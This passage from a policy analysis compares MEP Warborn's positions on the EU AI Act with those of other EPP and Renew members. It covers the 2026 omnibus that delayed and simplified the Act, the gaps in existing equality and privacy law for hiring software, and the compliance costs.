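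Warborn is right that EU equality law already forbids discrimination in hiring. The ban includes indirect discrimination, where a method that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. If a rejected applicant can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

Those facts are hard to find. She probably doesn't know how the software ranked her, and certainly not how it ranked everyone else. In the Meister case in 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to tell her can count against the employer. If she wins, usually only the employer pays, not the software firm. In Germany she can get no more than three months' pay if she wouldn't have got the job anyway.

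Privacy law is stronger, and part of it applies before any harm occurs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to assess the risks before they use software to evaluate people systematically in ways that seriously affect them. It also limits decisions made by a machine alone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and the same reasoning might well cover a CV ranking. Fines go up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. The overlap helps Warborn's case, because a company that already complies with the GDPR will find some of the AI Act familiar. But most of these GDPR duties fall on the employer, who usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

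The AI Act puts the main duties on the vendor, the firm able to carry them out. It has to look for bias, fix what it finds and document the work before the first sale. Public bodies that enforce equality law can then ask for the documents, which makes the existing ban on discrimination easier to enforce. Warborn overlooks this when he argues that the Act and equality law overlap.

It also costs the vendor more. Under equality law alone, a vendor need spend almost nothing unless its customers ask for proof that the software is fair, and rejected applicants bear most of the harm from its mistakes. The size of the AI Act's added cost is disputed. In 2021 the Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for the conformity check. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that opposed the Act, estimated that a smaller company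 would pay up to €400,000, mostly because it included setting up a quality management system from scratch. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, an analysis of the draft law, criticises the Commission's calculations and also examines the think tank's. For a thirty-person firm with €5 million in turnover, the Commission's estimate is at most 0.3% of a year's sales, which the firm could easily absorb. The think tank's is up to 8%, which might stop it from launching the product.

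Warborn's amendment would have spared the firm all of this, as long as a recruiter made the final decision. That is a weak safeguard, because a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the top 20, in which case the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

Existing law is not enough in this example, but the full set of high-risk duties may be more than the problem requires. A law that made the vendor test for bias and keep records, without a formal quality management system, would close most of the gap in protection for less money. Warborn's fallback position in the interview would allow such a law, but his amendment on recruitment would not. For now, applicants can rely only on existing law, because the AI omnibus postponed the Act's duties on recruitment software.

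### Harm that is severe or hard to undo

A court can compensate someone who missed out on a job, but it can do much less for someone a machine has killed. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European trade union officials Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. Afterwards, there is no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. In such a case, a law that acts only after harm comes too late for the victim and can't establish who was to blame.

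Warborn could fairly reply that machines already have to meet safety rules before sale, whether or not they contain AI. But those rules are also pre-emptive restrictions, and his amendments would have relied on them for cars, machines and much else. So we shouldn't take the slogan from the seminar literally. In the 2022 interview he wanted the law to focus on "preventing serious risks", and he seems to accept rules before sale only if there is a proven problem and a gap in existing law.

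He had also endorsed a more cautious view. In December 2021 he and 14 other EPP members, including Axel Voss, Eva Maydell and Henna Virkkunen, proposed a paragraph for the report of Parliament's special committee on AI. According to the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), they argued that controls by courts and agencies after the fact "will only scratch the surface" of the legal problems with new technologies, and that the EU had to combine these with checks beforehand. The tools they listed were fairly gentle, such as standards, certification and supervised testing, so the proposal doesn't flatly contradict what he said later. But they did concede that existing law and the courts were not enough.

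His amendments left little room for that concession. Under the Commission's proposal, officials deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list had to consider how easily people could reverse the outcome, and whether existing law already offered protection. A careful version of Warborn's argument depends on both questions, but he deleted them, along with the Commission's power to extend the list. He presumably wanted Parliament to keep control, since he proposed that the Commission review the list every year and propose a law if it needed changing. But the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so a law adding a new use of AI to the list could also take years, even if that use was killing people.

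The fewer checks there are before sale, the more it matters that victims can sue afterwards. The Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI, then withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026 members of Parliament were split over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Anyone who wants to rely on existing law has a strong reason to support such rules, even though they would raise companies' costs.

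Warborn does not appear to have addressed the risks from the most capable AI models. He tabled his amendments months before ChatGPT came out, and none of them deals with general-purpose models. Speakers at his seminar treated generative AI mainly as an economic opportunity, though his advisory board included Anders Sandberg and Lukas Finnveden of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, including advanced AI. Waiting for proof of a problem before regulating is hardest to defend for these models, because the first serious failure could be irreversible. But regulators know less about such failures than about biased hiring software, so early rules may miss the real danger. Warborn's exception for "serious risks" could cover these models, but he hasn't said whether it does.

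## Delaying and simplifying the AI Act: Warborn beside other EPP and Renew members

Politicians use "simplification" to mean three different things. The first is delaying duties, so the CV-ranking firm does the same work later. The second is removing overlaps between laws, so the firm does the work once instead of twice. The third is lowering protection, so the firm does less work and job applicants bear more of the risk. The AI omnibus does some of each and also adds a new ban.

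Warborn voted to delay and simplify the AI Act in June 2026, but he doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the changes or called for a delay. Other EPP members have said a good deal about them, but their statements show only what they and the group wanted.

### From open letters to a law

"Stop the clock" became a campaign in the summer of 2025. In June, dozens of European start-ups and investors, including the Swedish companies Lovable and Voi, asked the EU to pause the AI Act (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year delay to the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). Six days later, 43 associations asked the Commission to leave the Act unchanged (Agence Europe, *EDRi, BEUC and over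 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*).

Draghi partly joined the campaign in September. He called the Act a "source of uncertainty" but said its first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". He wanted to pause the next stage, the duties for high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

The following Monday, Commission official Yvo Volman told Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Newswav's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Warborn's breakfast seminar on simplifying technology rules, held the next morning, would have been an obvious occasion to join the calls for a delay had he wanted to.

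On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all. Its proposal left the bans and the duties for general-purpose AI in force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which was close to what Draghi had asked for. The new starting date would have depended on when technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament preferred fixed dates, so that companies could plan.

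Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June.

### What the omnibus changed

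The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

The delay also has a permanent effect. If a high-risk system was on the market before the starting date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. If our CV-ranking firm launches in November 2027, it can go on selling that version without ever meeting the high-risk duties. Software changes all the time, so its exemption may not last long, but a hospital scanner with AI inside could stay exempt for many years.

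The clearest attempt to remove overlapping rules concerns machinery. Makers of machines now need to follow only their own sector's safety rules, which must provide an equivalent level of protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary of the final text. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that in March, Parliament had wanted lighter duties for many more products, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. For high-risk products still under the Act, the final law requires the Commission to publish guidance on keeping the burden down.

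This part of the omnibus is the closest to Warborn's 2022 amendment exempting systems that sector rules already cover. But the machinery rules do not yet contain the AI Act's safeguards, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Ståhl and Romani describe the wait as a limbo for workers, but the duties for other products don't start before then either, which weakens their complaint about timing. Their better point is that although manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, voluntary standards can't give workers rights that the law doesn't. If the Commission writes weak safeguards, removing the overlap will have lowered protection.

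Other changes reduce what companies have to do or disclose:

- **Safety components.** An AI system now counts as a safety component only if it is likely to harm people's health and safety or damage property. Software that merely saves a machine some electricity no longer faces high-risk duties automatically. The emergency brake in Ståhl and Romani's forklift example would still meet the definition, because its failure could kill someone.
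- **Public register.** Some providers decide that their system is exempt even though its purpose is on the high-risk list. They must still register it, but with less information. The Commission had wanted to drop this duty altogether, and in 2022 Warborn wanted no public register at all.
- **Mid-sized firms.** "Small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets, get relief that the Act previously reserved for SMEs, such as simpler documentation.

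Parliament justified the last change by arguing that companies shouldn't lose help as soon as they grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's finding that French firms limit their growth to stay just below a size threshold supports this, although the omnibus moves the threshold rather than abolishing it. The thirty-person firm gains nothing from this change because it already had the relief, which some of its larger competitors now have too.

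The omnibus also lets more providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This change is hard to place under any of the three aims. Unless a firm knows which applicants belong to a minority, it can't easily check whether its software marks them down, so the change gives up some privacy for better protection against discrimination.

The ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, increases protection. It followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Providers can still market image generators that have adequate safeguards against such use. The EPP supported a ban but wanted it not to affect photo editing, healthcare and fashion.

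The ban is awkward for Warborn's idea that existing law is usually enough. Much of what people do with these apps was already illegal in many member states, but victims had to find and pursue whoever made the picture. The ban puts the duty on the company that supplies the tool, as the AI Act does with recruitment software. But it responds to a proven problem, which fits what he said at his seminar about targeting real ones.

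### Warborn's vote and the majority behind the law

HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that no EPP member voted against the final text and that all 21 Swedish members voted, with no abstentions. Warborn must therefore have voted in favour. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) does not list him for the March vote or the next one, so he was probably absent.

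We can't infer much from the June vote about what each member wanted, because members voted on the whole deal. With the August deadline seven weeks away, someone who wanted only the delay, or much deeper cuts, had good reason to accept it.

The AI omnibus passed with a different majority from the one Warborn used for Omnibus I. The EPP, the social democrats, Renew and the Greens supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour. The groups to the EPP's right had backed Parliament's position almost unanimously in March, but most of their members abstained in June. The ECR Group had already complained in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, published after the committee vote in March, that the text did too little for competitiveness. The final deal then left out most of the lighter duties for products that Parliament had asked for.

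### Other EPP members

Arba Kokalari's argument is the closest to Warborn's. When she was appointed co-rapporteur in January 2026, she told the press that Europe needed a better balance between innovation and protection to catch up with the United States and China, European Newsroom reported. In March she said that companies might leave useful features out of safe products because the rules were too strict or unclear (EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026)).

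In 2022 she had asked for a "permissive legislative framework" that would keep small firms from spending research money on needless compliance. Parltrack lists the amendment under her name, but it is one of the 63 that she shared with Warborn and Tomas Tobé, so the request was also Warborn's. In the same set, they kept the Commission's statement that the EU needed a legal framework for AI, although Warborn told the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise at around the same time that he wasn't convinced it needed one.

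Axel Voss, who negotiated for the EPP in the civil liberties committee, described the goal in March as "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies". Warborn, by contrast, had said of Omnibus I that he didn't mind the language of deregulation.

Voss's digital policy adviser, Kai Zenner, was more worried about delay. In 2025, before the Commission made its proposal, he wrote *Don't abandon our values* with Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee drafting the AI standards. They accepted that companies might need "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk duties, which is much less than the sixteen-month delay, but they called a long suspension a strategic error. They wanted one official package of checklists and guidance for small firms, and perhaps a central EU agency to enforce digital laws. Zenner was giving his own opinion, and Voss voted for Parliament's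 position in March.

Aura Salla, a Finnish member, took a similar line in June 2025. She said that a short delay might help the EU "get our act together", but that constant revision would itself create legal uncertainty (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*). Her concern about revision is fair, and Warborn's case tends to leave it out. A firm that has read the rules, hired someone and started its paperwork loses money when the rules change, even if they become lighter.

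Eva Maydell also voted for Parliament's position in March. Her vote was consistent with the view she and Voss had earlier expressed, that standards had to be ready before the Act took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the Act in October 2026 as a basis for trust.

The EPP is less united than its votes suggest. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), disputes inside the group interrupted Parliament's talks on the Digital Omnibus, the wider package that includes changes to data law.

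### Renew members

Michael McNamara, Kokalari's co-rapporteur, also co-chairs Parliament's working group on how the AI Act is implemented and enforced, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Both gave statements in the European Parliament's press release after the committee vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Kokalari talked about competitiveness, investment and overlapping laws. McNamara, who didn't mention costs to business, said he was glad of a compromise that "at least the centrist parties" could accept, and singled out the nudification ban.

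Like Warborn, the German liberal Svenja Hahn wanted lighter duties for companies, which makes her a more interesting comparison. In an amendment listed in Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, she proposed that developers of general-purpose AI should only have to meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and pass on necessary information to whoever adapted the system for a particular use. That is much less than the Act now requires for the most capable models. Warborn tabled nothing on the subject.

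Warborn and Hahn disagreed sharply about police use of AI. Both deleted the recitals that set out when police could use live facial recognition, but Warborn wanted to lift the ban and Hahn wanted one without exceptions. She also wanted to ban software that predicts whether a person will offend. Hahn therefore favoured light rules for business without favouring wide powers for the state. She voted for Parliament's position on the omnibus in March.

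Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led work on the original Act, signed the same amendments on live facial recognition and predictive policing, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. He had left Parliament before the omnibus, so he did not vote on it.

Within Renew, doubts about the omnibus came mostly from French members. Twelve of the group's members abstained in March, including Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, who had called the EU rulebook indigestible for small firms in the 2024 debate that Warborn opened. Eleven abstained in June, including most of the group's French delegation, according to *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026).

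| Member | An AI law at all? | Delay | Cut or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warborn (EPP) | Unconvinced in 2022 | No known call for one; voted for the omnibus | In 2022, cut most duties where other laws apply |
| Kokalari (EPP) | Yes, but a "permissive" one | Yes, with fixed dates | Cut overlaps with product law |
| Voss (EPP) | Yes, once standards are ready | Voted for it in March | Cut overlaps and costs |
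| Salla (EPP) | Wants stable rules | A short one | No known proposal |
| McNamara (Renew) | Helps oversee its enforcement | Yes, as part of a compromise | Add the nudification ban |
| Hahn (Renew) | Yes | Voted for it in March | In 2022, cut duties on general-purpose AI; add bans on police uses |
| Tudorache (Renew) | Yes, co-led it | No known view | In 2022, add bans on police uses |

In 2022 Warborn was more sceptical of the AI Act than anyone else in the table. None of the omnibus negotiators proposed repealing the Act, and it still contains most of what his amendments would have removed.

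### Arguments for and against the delay

The practical case for delay is that the EU wasn't ready. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service, explains that the technical standards were late and that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Small firms are the least able to cope with this. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* makes this case for small technology companies, warning that early enforcement could turn the Act into a competitive disadvantage. Warborn's concern for small firms is a strong argument for delay, whether or not he made that argument himself.

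Draghi's reason for a pause was to study the drawbacks, which is harder to act on than waiting for standards to be published. Such a pause has no obvious end, because most of the drawbacks will show up only once companies have to comply. Regulators can learn something from supervised testing, but not what the rules cost thousands of ordinary firms.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the whole law. In *AI Omnibus deal*, it argues that the delay is not a neutral administrative step, because employers, police forces and public services already use AI on people who must now wait longer for the Act's protection. EDRi would have preferred guidance, money for enforcement and faster work on standards. Supporters of the delay can answer that duties without standards or regulators would have protected few people in August 2026, but rejected applicants have to rely on existing law until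 December 2027.

As a compromise, the EU could have started the duties on time and postponed the fines. Firms would then have had to make an honest attempt to comply, without risking a fine for guessing wrong. Warborn's 2022 amendment to start fines a year later shows that he had thought about separating the two. But small firms would still have had to pay for the guesswork, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared.

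EDRi's other main objection is that if companies see that legislators will reopen a law before it applies, they have a reason to lobby instead of preparing, and those that prepared early look foolish. Salla reached much the same conclusion from a business perspective. The argument is strong against a second delay but weaker against the first, because the standards really were missing.

EDRi also complains that the Commission reopened the Act without a proper impact assessment. Warborn had promised that the EPP would send back proposals that lacked one, but 167 of the 168 EPP members who took part in the June vote supported the omnibus.

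People who wanted a lighter Act were disappointed too. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, had asked legislators to pass the delay quickly and deal with the Act's structure separately. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission hadn't raised the computing threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and will require almost as much in December 2027.

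EDRi and Raposo make incompatible claims about how much changed. Raposo is closer on listed uses such as recruitment, since the core duties survive and only the date has moved. For machinery, the answer depends on safeguards that the Commission has yet to write. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. In that case, the CV-ranking firm will face the same guesswork it would have faced in August 2026. The Commission's original proposal tried to avoid this problem, at least until its final deadline.
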